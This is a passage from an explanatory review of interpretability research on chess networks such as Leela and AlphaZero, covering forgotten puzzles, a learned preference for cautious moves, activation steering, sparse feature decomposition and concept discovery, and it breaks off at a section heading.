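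Some methods related to the logit lens train an extra decoder to reproduce the network's final answer from its earlier layers. Such a decoder would tend to hide the disagreements that the team wanted to study. Their method avoids this problem because it trains nothing. However, the last step of Leela's policy was never trained to read layer 8, so a strange choice there may only mean that the activations are in a form unsuited to that step.

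To measure how well each layer plays, the team played the readings against each other in a tournament, with 400 games per pair. The reading at the input scored 351 Elo, and the one at layer 5 scored 993. Ratings then rose slowly to 1117 at layer 11, before jumping to 1356, 1670 and finally 2268 for the full network. Part of this late jump may not reflect better chess, because the activations also get closer to the form that the policy's last step can use.

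Playing strength rises almost steadily from layer to layer, but the preferred move in a single position often changes back and forth. In 10,000 positions from games between chess programs, the early layers' move rankings typically correlated negatively with the final ranking, and the correlation stayed low until about layer 12.

### Forgotten puzzles

The team calls a puzzle forgotten if the winning move has the highest probability at some intermediate layer but not in the output. They searched the Lichess collection with filters much like those of Jenner and colleagues, except that Leela had to miss the first move while still giving each of the player's later moves a probability above 50%. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves and that passed the same filters.

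In one forgotten puzzle, Black's queen can capture on f1 with check and force mate.

| Black's move | Layer 0 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen captures on f1 (wins) | 45.7% | 59.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen captures on h2 | 23.8% | 25.9% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Queen retreats to c8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
| Queen retreats to d7 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |

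The probability Leela assigns to the winning capture falls from 88.3% to 5.8% in the last two layers. Leela instead retreats the queen to c8, after which Stockfish evaluates Black as almost five pawns behind.

As in this example, Leela typically replaces a violent move with a quiet one. The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, and Leela's final choice is a quiet move in 68.3% of them. Sacrifices are much rarer in the ordinary puzzles that Leela solves, but some of this difference comes from the filters.

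Leela had not actually solved every forgotten puzzle. In the table, the winning capture already has 45.7% at layer 0, and the capture on h2, which loses badly, has 23.8%. A single layer is unlikely to have found the mate, so it probably just favours captures. The solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice in 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, so a crude preference for such moves will sometimes pick the right one by chance.

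There is also a selection effect. An earlier layer can solve some of the puzzles that Leela answers wrongly even if that layer is weaker overall, just as weaker students correctly answer a few of the questions that the best student misses. Leela need not have forgotten anything. Just before its last layer, the winning move ranks first in 43.7% of forgotten puzzles and 76.7% of solved ones, so the earlier layer is weaker. We should therefore expect some forgotten puzzles in any network whose layers disagree. It is more interesting that Leela so often gives up a sacrifice for a quiet move.

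### Whether look-ahead had failed

Leela seems to look ahead even when it misses these sacrifices. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles and found similar patterns. In the puzzle with the capture on f1, for example, cutting the look-ahead connection in L12H12 lowered the winning move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

In forgotten puzzles, a probe could decode the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Probes on a network with random parameters also did worse on forgotten puzzles, so the gap may arise because their third moves are harder to predict from the board, rather than because look-ahead works slightly worse.

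The team concludes that look-ahead operates normally in forgotten puzzles. The tests support this on average, but they don't show that look-ahead ranked the winning move first. The most direct evidence comes from cutting the connections in both L12H12 and L13H3 in all 3,781 forgotten puzzles where the winning move still leads just before the last layer. The move lost its lead in 32.2% of them (about 1,200 of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles overall), compared with 8.4% for the control cuts. Some of those 1,200 would probably have changed after any cut of this size. The team calls these rates lower bounds because other heads can carry the same information. For most forgotten puzzles, we don't yet know whether the intermediate answer came from look-ahead or from something simpler.

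In forgotten puzzles, Leela's average estimate of the player's winning probability is only 21.6%, compared with 63.0% in solved ones. This seems at first to count against the team's account that Leela has found a winning combination, but the estimate rises to 75.6% after the winning move is played.

As in solved puzzles, the estimate before the move reflects the risk that Leela will play a move other than the correct one. The same weighted average over Leela's possible moves gives 23.0%, close to the actual estimate of 21.6%. This explains the low figure but doesn't show whether Leela had found the win earlier, because the value network reads the last layer, where any override has already happened. A better test would be to read the value estimate at layer 12, in the same way as the moves.

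### A learned preference for safety

A chess player who saw Leela retreat its queen instead of sacrificing it would call the move cautious. Players learn to protect their pieces and shelter their king, which is good advice in most positions but not when a sacrifice wins by force. Sandmann and colleagues guessed that Leela had learned a similar habit, which they call a safety prior.

To test the guess, they needed a measure of how cautious each layer is. They used Stockfish 8's evaluation terms, but not by training probes to find them in the activations. Instead, they asked how much a term would change, on average, if Leela chose its move at random according to a layer's probabilities. For a term c, a position s and a layer ℓ, this expected change is

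Δc_ℓ = Σₘ π_ℓ(m) [c(sₘ) − c(s)],

where π_ℓ(m) is the probability that layer ℓ gives to move m, and sₘ is the position after that move. Suppose a layer gives 80% to a move that makes the player's king safer by 10 hundredths of a pawn, and 20% to a move that exposes it by 30. The expected change is then 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = +2. If another layer gives the same moves 40% and 60%, the expected change is −14, so that layer is less cautious. (These figures are invented.)

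The team calculated this for 10,000 positions from games between strong chess programs. They focused on four terms: the safety of the player's own king, the vulnerability of the opponent's king, the player's threats and the opponent's. Early and middle layers favoured moves that attack. Later layers gave more weight to moves that protect the player's king and reduce the opponent's threats.

This trend fits the hypothesis, but a general improvement in play could also produce it. The last three layers add more than 1,100 Elo points, and strong players leave fewer pieces undefended in ordinary positions than weak players. As with the AlphaZero probes, it is hard to separate a Stockfish term from good play in general. The terms also describe only the position right after the move, so a queen sacrifice that forces mate two moves later gets no credit for the mate and may look reckless.

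### Steering Leela towards risk

To test whether caution causes the wrong answers, the team changed Leela's activations to make its play less cautious. For each Stockfish term and each layer, they calculated which small change to the activations would most increase the term's expected change under the final policy. Averaging over all squares and 10,000 positions gave a single direction **v** of length 1. They then added it to the activations on every square:

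**h**′ = **h** + α r **v**,

where r is the average length of the activations at that layer and α sets the strength. A negative α makes Leela give less weight to the term.

The team tried 12 steering strengths at every layer on 10,000 ordinary puzzles. They chose the best strength on a random half of the puzzles and measured the result on the other half, because using the same puzzles for both would exaggerate the benefit. They repeated this with 200 random splits. Without steering, Leela solved 88.6% of the puzzles. Steering it at layer 13 to put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats raised this to 92.4%.

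At the best strength, α = −0.5, steering gained 519 puzzles and lost 129 that Leela had solved before. The losses are unsurprising, since some puzzles require a careful move. The team then applied the same setting to the separate set of forgotten puzzles, which had not been used to choose it. After they removed 53 puzzles that were also in the ordinary sample, steering recovered 71.7% of the rest.

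As a control, the team steered with 50 random directions and chose their strengths in the same way. The safety terms did much better, so the gain doesn't come from just any disturbance to the network. But random directions are a weak control, because the team had calculated the safety directions specifically to change Leela's moves. The other Stockfish terms are a stricter control. Many of them also beat the random directions, but in all 200 splits, the best combination of term, layer and strength used a safety term.

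Steering may improve Leela's results only by making it choose more captures and checks, which are often right in puzzles. The team measured how well each term distinguishes captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from other candidate moves. Terms that distinguished these moves well also tended to steer better, but three of the four safety terms improved Leela's results more than this relation predicts. The fourth, the safety of the player's own king, helped only in the last layers.

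In the ordinary sample, steering recovered 62.4% of the puzzles that Leela had forgotten, but it also solved 34.4% of those that Leela had never solved at any layer. These percentages imply that about 280 of the 519 gained puzzles were forgotten ones. In the other 240 or so, as far as the readings show, there was no correct answer to override. A general push towards riskier moves will help whether or not Leela has solved a puzzle internally, and it will work more often on forgotten puzzles if their solutions start with a higher probability.

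Steering at an early layer gives better evidence of an override. At layer 2, giving more weight to the vulnerability of the opponent's king raised the solve rate to 92.1% and recovered 240 forgotten puzzles. In those puzzles, the winning move's probability stayed close to its usual course through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds appeared only in the last layer. Early steering therefore seems to have weakened whatever pushes the winning move's probability down at the end.

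### Whether the training asked for the quiet move

Leela's policy learns to match the search, not to solve puzzles. If the search in self-play also missed these sacrifices, the policy would be correctly matching its training target when it chose the quiet moves. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search on every forgotten puzzle with the settings that had generated Leela's training data.

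The search put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the winning move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, Leela would have learned to play the sacrifice, but they most likely never did. The team infers that Leela has a preference that works in the positions it trained on and also applies it to unusual positions, where it fails.

This check makes it unlikely that the training target is at fault, but it doesn't show that the last layer is a defect. The last layer raises the median probability of the winning move from 46.9% to 79.5% in solved puzzles and lowers it from 26.2% to 15.9% in forgotten ones. Removing the layer would do far more harm than good, unless the program also used search.

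Search recovers most of the forgotten moves. The complete engine found the winning move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles when limited to eight positions, and in 97.8% when limited to 800. Using the policy from just before the last layer raised these figures to 75.3% and 98.6%. The override therefore slows the search but rarely prevents it from finding these moves.

### Predicting behaviour from an algorithm

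Jenner and colleagues showed that Leela uses information about a future move when it solves certain puzzles. But a researcher who finds the same information in a new position would often be wrong to expect Leela to play the winning move. Of the puzzles that passed the filters and that Leela solves at some layer, 27% are forgotten, meaning that its final answer is wrong. Most of the forgotten puzzles that the team could test by patching show signs of look-ahead. In the ordinary sample, only about 5% are forgotten, so the risk of this mistake depends a lot on which positions a researcher chooses. Researchers also can't infer from a wrong answer that a network hasn't computed the right one.

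To predict what a network will do, researchers need to know both the algorithm they have found and how the network's other computations affect the output. For Leela, they have a plausible description of the competing influence but don't know how it works. The team suspects that the small network in the last layer does much of the overriding, but they have not identified which activations it responds to or how it distinguishes a sacrifice from a blunder. The steering directions don't show this, because the team defined them by their effect on Leela's moves rather than by where Leela represents safety.

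The missing mechanism matters because a bias can be real, and seem to explain an error, without being its main cause. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) examines language models that give a wrong answer when the right one is decodable from their activations. The models' outputs leaned towards the wrong alternative, and this lean was linked to frequency, but removing the direction associated with frequency rarely recovered the right answer. The evidence for a safety preference in Leela is stronger, since steering recovered most forgotten puzzles. However, pushing a network towards risk is not the same as removing the part that makes it cautious.

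Forgotten puzzles also appear in four other Leela networks, of different sizes and generations, but the team did all its patching, ablation and steering on one network. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), which trains a larger Leela network further and draws on these findings, acknowledges that they come from a smaller one. Repeating the steering on the larger network with the same Stockfish term would be useful. Researchers should also put any proposed mechanism to a harder test by using it to predict, before they see the output, which sacrifices Leela will play and which it will forget.

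## Splitting Leela into features without human labels

In most of the tests so far, researchers started with a human idea, such as a Stockfish term or the square of a future move, and looked for it in the network. They can instead have an algorithm split the network's activations into parts, without any chess labels, and then use their knowledge of chess to interpret the parts and check the interpretation. McGrath and colleagues' matrix factorisation of AlphaZero was an early attempt. Lin and colleagues have taken the idea furthest, splitting a whole Leela network into almost half a million features.

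### Sparse features in earlier studies

A network usually has more to represent than it has neurons (its individual units), so one neuron takes part in many unrelated computations. Researchers call this superposition. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo it by approximating the activations **x** as

**x** ≈ Σ fᵢ**d**ᵢ + **b**,

where each **d**ᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and fᵢ is its strength in the current position. Training rewards a close approximation in which only a few features are active at once.

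In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), Karvonen, Wright and colleagues tried splitting two small networks into features. The networks had learned to continue lists of chess or Othello moves. Board games suit the purpose because a program can check whether a feature corresponds to a description such as "a knight on f3". Precision (P) is the share of the feature's activations where the description is true, and recall (R) is the share of true cases where the feature is active. The F1 score combines them as 2PR/(P + R).

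For every piece and square, Karvonen and colleagues looked for the one feature that matched best. In the chess network, the average F1 was 0.48, compared with 0.11 for a network with random parameters. When they combined all the features that identified a piece with at least 95% precision, they reconstructed the board with an F1 of 0.85. Linear probes reached 0.98, so the autoencoders had lost some information in the activations. Both autoencoder scores depend on a list of properties that the researchers wrote, so a feature that matches nothing on the list doesn't count toward either score.

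*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) applied a variant of the sparse autoencoder to a convolutional Leela network. The method compared positions from good and worse continuations to isolate features that matter for planning. The results were weak. A probe that used the features to distinguish the two kinds of position had an F1 of 0.578, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. Poupart chose by hand which features to interpret, including one for rook threats, and concluded that human experts may have to stay involved.

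### Replacing Leela's layers

Lin and colleagues studied BT4, a Leela transformer with 15 layers and 1,024 activations per square. Without search, it solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles from Lichess and 70.7% of mate-in-five puzzles.

Each layer has attention heads and a small network called an MLP, which processes each square separately. The team trained a sparse substitute for both. The substitute for the MLP is called a transcoder and computes

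**z** = Top-K(**W**_E **x** + **b**_E), **ŷ** = **W**_D **z** + **b**_D.

The input **x** is what the MLP receives on one square. The table **W**_E turns it into 16,384 scores, one for each feature. Top-K keeps the K largest scores (Lin and colleagues used K = 30) and sets the others to zero. With K = 2, for example, the scores 0.1, 3.0, −0.5 and 1.2 would become 0, 3.0, 0 and 1.2. **W**_D then adds up the directions of the remaining features, each multiplied by its score, and training brings the sum **ŷ** close to the MLP's real output. Because a transcoder predicts the MLP's output from its input, it describes a step of the computation rather than the activations at one point, as an autoencoder does.

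For attention, the team used the design from *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025). An ordinary attention head moves a whole list of numbers and may do several jobs at once. In this design, each feature moves a single number, so a researcher can see how much each square contributed to the result on another. In language models, He and colleagues found that about a quarter of these features were spread over several ordinary heads. Leela's head L12H12 may likewise be only part of a mechanism, or parts of several.

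The substitutes account for more than 60% of the variance in each layer's output, and attention in the middle layers is the hardest to reproduce. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) describes the missing part as "dark matter", because it may contain features that the method has not found. The missing part can't appear in Lin and colleagues' explanations, but it still contributes to the network's play because they make their interventions in the original network.

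### Checking features against written rules

To interpret a feature, the team looked at the squares where it was most active. In Maia-3, *Chessformer* found features that made little sense from the positions alone but became clear once the team saw which squares activated them.

Three chess players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, scored BT4's features and MLP neurons from 1 to 5 for how consistent their activations looked, without knowing which kind they were scoring. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, attention features 3.73 and neurons 2.05. This is good evidence that the features are easier to interpret than neurons, but people can look at a set of boards and see a common theme that a stricter test would reject.

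Lin and colleagues therefore wrote a chess rule for each of 21 features and measured its precision and recall. The table shows six of them.

| Squares where the feature should be active | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| Squares the player's bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Opponent's piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Square where the opponent's queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |
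| Squares of the same colour as the player's king's square | 100% | 8.6% |
| Starting square of Leela's preferred move | 88.0% | 1.7% |

The perfect score for knights shows that the method works, but Leela's input already contains the knights' positions. The feature for mate threats is more interesting. Few squares meet its rule, so a precision of 67% is far better than chance, but it is inactive for nine out of ten such threats. It is in the second layer, before the network has done much computation, so it may respond to a few common arrangements of queen and king.

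High precision can also mean little. One rule requires only that a square have the same colour as the king's square. Half the board qualifies, so a feature active at random would score 50%. The actual feature scores 100%, but it is active on fewer than one in ten of the qualifying squares, and the rule doesn't explain which ones. The team labels another feature as marking squares where the player's queen or rook can give checkmate, but the rule used to test it requires only a check.

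Another way to test a feature's meaning is to see how it affects play. Jiao and colleagues amplified features in Maia-2 and checked whether its moves dealt with the relevant concept, such as a threat to a piece. At the ratings where Maia-2 made mistakes, this reduced the share of moves that failed to address the concept from 93.7% to 48.6%, while amplifying random features reduced it to 83.8%.

### A missed mate in one

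In the position Lin and colleagues examine most closely, White can give checkmate by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen (Qxh7). White's bishop on d3 protects the queen there, and Black's rook on f7 can't capture it because Black's own knight is in the way on g7. BT4 gives the mate a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for capturing the knight with a pawn and 26.1% for capturing on d7 with the queen.

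To trace the source of a move, the team removes one feature at a time and measures the change in the move's probability. They remove a feature by steering with α = −1, where steering adds α times the feature's own contribution to the activations. They keep the 200 features with the largest effects and connect two of them if removing the earlier one changes the later one by more than 10%. They call the result a reasoning pathway.

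In the pathway for Qxh7, three attention features carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7. Cutting that connection in all three lowered the move's probability from 28.75% to 23.35%, a fall of 0.28 in log odds. Reversing the features instead (α = −2) lowered it to 0.7%. The team attributes the small first effect to similar features in other layers, which is plausible. The larger effect doesn't show how much Leela relies on the bishop, because reversed features may never occur in normal play.

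The test with Black's rook is more convincing, because chess knowledge predicts the result. One feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends along its row. It is active on g7 but not on h7, correctly, because the knight blocks the rook. When the team copied the activation from g7 to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn, the probability of Qxh7 fell to 9.3%. A later feature that marks targets for the queen also became inactive on h7. Copying an unrelated feature to the same square would have been a useful control.

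Lin and colleagues attribute the missed mate to White's pawn on g2, which protects the queen on h3. Without the pawn, BT4 gives Qxh7 a probability of 91.7%. If the pawn stays but the first-layer feature that detects it is removed, the probability is 90.6%. In their account, the pawn makes White's position seem secure, so Leela gives too much weight to defence and misses the immediate win.

The pawn clearly matters, but the evidence for the team's explanation is weak. Removing the pawn feature weakened a later feature for queen exchanges by 37%, which the team takes to mean that Leela now treats the queen as unprotected and prefers to move it. But the queen's other move, the capture on d7, fell from 26.1% to 0.3%. And reversing the queen-exchange feature directly raised Qxh7 by only 3.6 percentage points, while removing the pawn feature raised it by about 62.

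In most of the forgotten puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues found in a smaller Leela network, a quiet move replaced the winning one. Here, BT4's first choice is instead a capture that gives check. Reading BT4's preferred move at each layer would show whether Qxh7 was ahead before the final output.

### Separate pathways for different moves

Lin and colleagues also compared the pathways for Leela's two most probable moves across many positions. They took the 100 most influential features for each move and divided the number in both sets by the number in at least one. The average overlap was 7.05%, or about 13 shared features, compared with 0.17% for random sets of features. It fell to 1.63%, or about three features, when Leela strongly preferred one move, and rose to 13.7% when both moves started from the same square.

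Features in one move's pathway also affect each other much more than they affect the other move's pathway. In positions where Leela strongly preferred one move, removing a feature changed later features in the same pathway by an average of 67.1% and those in the other pathway by 1.8%. The team concludes that Leela evaluates candidate moves in parallel.

Some of this separation follows from Leela's design. The policy computes a move's score from its starting and target squares, so features in the last layer can affect the score only from those squares. The second move in the confident positions also has a probability below 10%, so Leela may have done little computation on it.

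Parallel pathways are compatible with look-ahead because they belong to alternative first moves, while look-ahead connects a first move with what follows. Lin and colleagues traced the same knight sacrifice on g6 that Jenner and colleagues used as an example. The pathway for the knight move includes features for the rook's attack on h4, and an attention feature in the last layer brings this information to g6. The pathway also includes a feature for the h7 pawn's control of g6. This feature is relevant to whether Leela represents Black's reply, which earlier tests could not detect. However, the pawn already controls g6 in the current position, so the feature doesn't show that Leela represents the pawn capturing the knight.

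The separation is evidence against a search in which the result of one line determines how Leela examines another. It also fits the simpler reading of Cruz's result on puzzles with two lines, that one first move gains only because the other loses. But Lin and colleagues measured these influences by removing one feature at a time. Other features can make up for a missing one, as the three bishop features show, so this method may underestimate how much the pathways interact.

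### Features that no rule describes

Lin and colleagues suggest that low recall often results from feature splitting, in which a network has several narrow features where people have one concept. BT4 might have separate features for mate threats along a row, along a diagonal and next to the king. If so, several features together should cover nearly all mate threats without losing precision. Karvonen and colleagues combined features this way for the positions of pieces, but Lin and colleagues don't report doing so for mate threats. Without that test, a feature with low recall might instead represent something that often accompanies a mate threat.

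The 21 published rules cover a tiny part of BT4's 491,520 features. Writing rules by hand is slow, and the team found that language models could not yet interpret the features reliably. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) automated the work for a small network that plays Othello on a 6×6 board. For each feature, a program fitted a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions about the game. The trees matched 58.1% of transcoder features with an F1 above 0.99 in the first layer, but only 1.8% in the sixth and last layer.

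The sparse substitutes barely changed how well the network predicted legal moves, so poor reconstruction is an unlikely cause of the decline. Zhang instead blames the vocabulary, estimating that the available questions were inadequate for 13% to 20% of features.

Finding a feature in Leela that no rule describes is not in itself evidence of new chess knowledge. Zhang's network had unexplained features too, but its training on random legal games did not reward learning strategy, so those features are very unlikely to be strategic insights. They may be awkward combinations of ordinary facts about the board, and Leela probably has features like these as well.

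Other features may be products of the method. Top-K activates 30 features on every square, even an empty one in a quiet corner. Zhang tried Top-K and abandoned it because simple positions activated features that carried little information. A fixed number can also be too small for complex positions. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that more features became active in Othello networks as the board grew more complex.

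A move that surprises people can come from familiar features. In one middlegame, only a knight sacrifice keeps White's advantage. BT4 finds it, but the team's strongest player would have preferred a natural bishop move. The features the team could interpret in the sacrifice's pathway correspond to familiar ideas, such as opening a file for a rook and preparing a queen check.

To test whether an unexplained feature is noise or unfamiliar knowledge, a researcher could remove it and use Stockfish to evaluate the moves Leela then plays. If Leela plays worse in positions where the feature had been active, and removing other features of similar strength does less harm, the feature contributes to Leela's play. Strong players could then study those positions to see whether they recognise the idea.

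## Finding concepts in AlphaZero that human games lack

Players noticed unfamiliar ideas in these programs' games years before researchers looked for them inside a network. The most famous case is from AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Its 37th move in the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone that presses an opposing stone diagonally from above. In an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), David Silver of DeepMind says Go players learn to make this move only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), Hassabis recalls that professional commentators first took the move for a mistake, and that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo.

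A surprising move can come from an idea that people already have. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the chance of move 37 at 1 in 10,000, and gives the same figure for a move by Lee that helped him win the fourth game. A surprising move can also come from search rather than from an idea stored in the network. According to *Learning to Play*, the professional player Fan Hui examined AlphaGo's data after the match and found that it had not been considering move 37 until White played move 36. The search may have found the move by calculating in that particular position.

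General ideas are easier to find in a large collection of games. In *Game Changer*, Sadler and Regan studied more than two thousand of AlphaZero's games and sorted their findings into themes. A *Book review* on Chess.com gives the number as 2,350, all played against Stockfish in early 2018. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) describes one of the themes, the "march of the rook's pawn". When the opponent has castled kingside, AlphaZero often advances its h-pawn to h6, where it restricts the opponent's king.

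Before AlphaZero existed, players already had all the words in that description, such as rook's pawns, castled kings and kings short of squares, so Sadler and Regan knew what to look for. A pattern that has no name, or that develops slowly on both sides of the board, is much easier to miss.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to extract concepts from AlphaZero without starting from players' vocabulary. They published a revised version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). They call what the machine knows M and what people know H, and look for M − H, what only the machine knows. They count new ways of reasoning with familiar ideas as knowledge, but not pure computing power. They give move 37 as an example of M − H, although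 Fan Hui's account leaves open how much of the move came from calculation.

### From rejected lines to a concept vector

The team started with two versions of AlphaZero that differed by 75 Elo points, so the stronger one would score about 61% against the other. They kept the positions from AlphaZero's games where the two policy networks preferred different moves. Such a disagreement probably comes from something AlphaZero learned late in training, which is therefore unlikely to be elementary. But two networks can also prefer different moves that are equally good, as happened with the Ruy Lopez in McGrath and colleagues' training runs.

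For each position, MCTS supplies the line it chose and other lines that it examined and rejected. Let **z**ₜ⁺ be the activations at some layer after t moves of the chosen line, and **z**ₜ⁻ the activations after t moves of a rejected one. The team looks for a concept vector **v** that solves

minimise ‖**v**‖₁ subject to **v**ᵀ**z**ₜ⁺ ≥ **v**ᵀ**z**ₜ⁻ for every t ≤ T,

where T is the length of the line. The constraints require the concept to be at least as strong along the chosen line as along the rejected one at every step. Minimising the sum of absolute weights keeps the vector sparse, as it did for the probes.

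In this form, a vector of zeros satisfies every constraint and has the smallest possible sum, so a usable version needs a margin. In an invented example, **v**ᵀ**z**ₜ⁺ must exceed **v**ᵀ**z**ₜ⁻ by at least 1, and a layer has only three activations.

| Position | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 move | (3, 2, 0) | (1, 1, 3) | (2, 1, −3) |
| After 2 moves | (4, 1, 2) | (2, 2, 1) | (2, −1, 1) |

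Only the first activation is higher in the chosen line both times. The solution is **v** = (0.5, 0, 0), which gives the chosen line scores of 1.5 and 2.0 and the rejected line scores of 0.5 and 1.0. If another rejected line had a first activation of 5 after two moves, this vector would fail and the method would have to find a different one. Schut and colleagues add rejected lines that branch off from the chosen one at later points because each rules out some vectors that fit by chance.

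Some plans are good because they prevent something, such as the loss of a piece. For these, the team reverses the inequality to require that the concept be weaker along the chosen line. If a concept matters only to the player whose plan it is, they apply the constraints to every second position. They also ignore pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts, since AlphaZero's choice between them may be arbitrary.

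Even with the extra lines, one position supplies perhaps a few dozen constraints, while a real layer can have 16,384 activations. Some vector will almost always satisfy the constraints, whether or not the network uses anything like it. Schut and colleagues expect many of the vectors to represent familiar concepts or to apply only to a single position. It is also hard to tell a concept apart from who is winning. AlphaZero by definition rates the chosen line more highly, so a vector that measured only its value estimate would satisfy most of the constraints.

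### Known concepts and amplification

Schut and colleagues first tested the optimisation on concepts that people had already defined. For a concept visible in a single position, the constraint can be **v**ᵀ**z** ≥ 0 for every position known to contain it. They report that the method recovers high-quality vectors for known concepts from little data.

This check is necessary, but it tests an easier task than finding a new concept. A labelled concept comes with many positions that people agree show it, and all of them constrain the same vector. A new concept can start from the lines of a single position, and there is nobody to confirm that those lines share an idea.

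The 2023 preprint also tests concept amplification, a form of steering. Researchers strengthen a concept's vector in AlphaZero's activations and check whether the network's play changes as the concept would suggest. A vector can satisfy every constraint and still represent only a side effect of good play that AlphaZero never uses, such as the opponent's pieces having fewer squares. Amplification can expose such a vector, though like any steering it may produce unnatural activations.

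The main text of the 2025 article doesn't discuss amplification, and it describes causal links between concepts and a model's predictions as a general difficulty for concept-based explanations. Its argument for the new concepts relies instead on two filters.

### Whether a weaker network can learn the concept

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge, and knowledge as something that one can pass on and use. They therefore kept only the concepts that another network could learn from examples.

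To find examples of a concept, they ran the search on other positions and kept those where the vector satisfied the same kind of constraints. They call these positions prototypes. The student was an earlier copy of AlphaZero, namely the latest one that agreed with the fully trained network on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. Such a student understands chess but apparently not the concept. The team then trained it on some of the prototypes to reduce

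Σ KL(π_teacher(x), π_student(x)),

where the sum runs over the training positions x, and KL measures how far the student's move probabilities are from the teacher's. Finally, they counted how often the two agreed on the best move in prototypes that the student had not seen.

A weak player will learn something from almost any lesson by a strong one, so the team trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games as a control. In the examples shown, the student was AlphaZero after 16,000 training steps. It learned to handle a concept's prototypes faster from other prototypes than from random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it had reached a level on the others that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play.

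However, students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did, so some of the benefit must be general. The prototypes may just be better training examples, perhaps because the difference between a good and a bad move is larger in them. A comparison with students trained on a different concept's prototypes would be more informative. The students also learn only to copy moves, so if many prototypes had similar openings or pawn structures, they could do well on unseen prototypes by recognising those similarities. A random split into training and test positions would not prevent this.

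The filter does help exclude vectors that measure only who is winning. Such a vector would have prototypes of every kind, so a student trained on them should learn little more than it would from random positions, and the filter should reject the vector.

This step removed 97.6% of the concepts. The figure is weaker evidence about AlphaZero than it seems, because Schut and colleagues connect it with their rule for choosing a student. They may have dropped some concepts because no saved copy made a suitable student, rather than because the concepts were unlearnable.

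### Whether human games contain the concept

The team compared AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games to decide where to look for new concepts. They ran positions from both through AlphaZero's network and put each layer's activations into a table with one row per position. The rank of a table is the number of independent directions its rows span, and the team used it as a rough substitute for the number of concepts. They took 17,184 positions, more than the number of activations in any layer, so that the sample size would not limit the rank.

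| Layer | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 (last shared layer) | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 (policy) | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

Schut and colleagues concentrated on two layers. At layer 19, AlphaZero's games span 412 more directions than human games, a difference of about 5%, and in the policy layer they span 227 more. The ranks of the input are almost equal for the two sets of games, so the team concludes that something other than more varied positions must explain the difference.

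That conclusion is too strong. Suppose the input records only whether White has a knight on f5 and a queen on h4, each as a separate value. One set of games contains positions with only the knight or only the queen on its square, and another set also contains positions with both. The input has rank 2 in both sets. But if a later layer also computes whether both pieces are present, that layer has rank 2 in the first set and rank 3 in the second. The extra direction comes from an arrangement of pieces that the first set lacks and requires no new idea about chess. It would also help to know how much the rank differs between two samples of human games.

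The filter for individual concepts uses the same tables. From each one, the team calculates the directions that capture the most of the activations, **u**ᵢʰ for human games and **u**ᵢᵃ for AlphaZero's. They then try to rebuild the concept vector from the first k directions of each kind. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors,

min_β ‖**v** − Σ βᵢ**u**ᵢʰ‖² − min_γ ‖**v** − Σ γᵢ**u**ᵢᵃ‖²,

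where both sums run from i = 1 to k, and β and γ are the weights that make each error as small as possible. If the human directions account for 55% of the squared length of **v** and AlphaZero's account for 60%, the errors for a vector of length 1 are 0.45 and 0.40, and the score is 0.05 (again with invented figures). The team uses the same k on both sides because AlphaZero's larger rank would otherwise give its games an advantage. They accept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions do better at every k they try.

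The novelty filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability filter. Of every 1,000 vectors, about 24 were teachable, and about 17 of those also counted as novel.

Nearly three quarters of the teachable concepts passed the novelty test, which is not surprising. The vectors came from positions in AlphaZero's games and from lines in its search, so they would probably be easier to reconstruct accurately from its games than from human games, even if the underlying ideas were familiar. A researcher could measure this bias by extracting vectors for well-known concepts, such as a passed pawn, from the same positions and counting how many pass the test. The test also sets no minimum difference, so a concept can count as novel even when it can be reconstructed almost as well from human games.

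### Absent from human games, or unknown to experts

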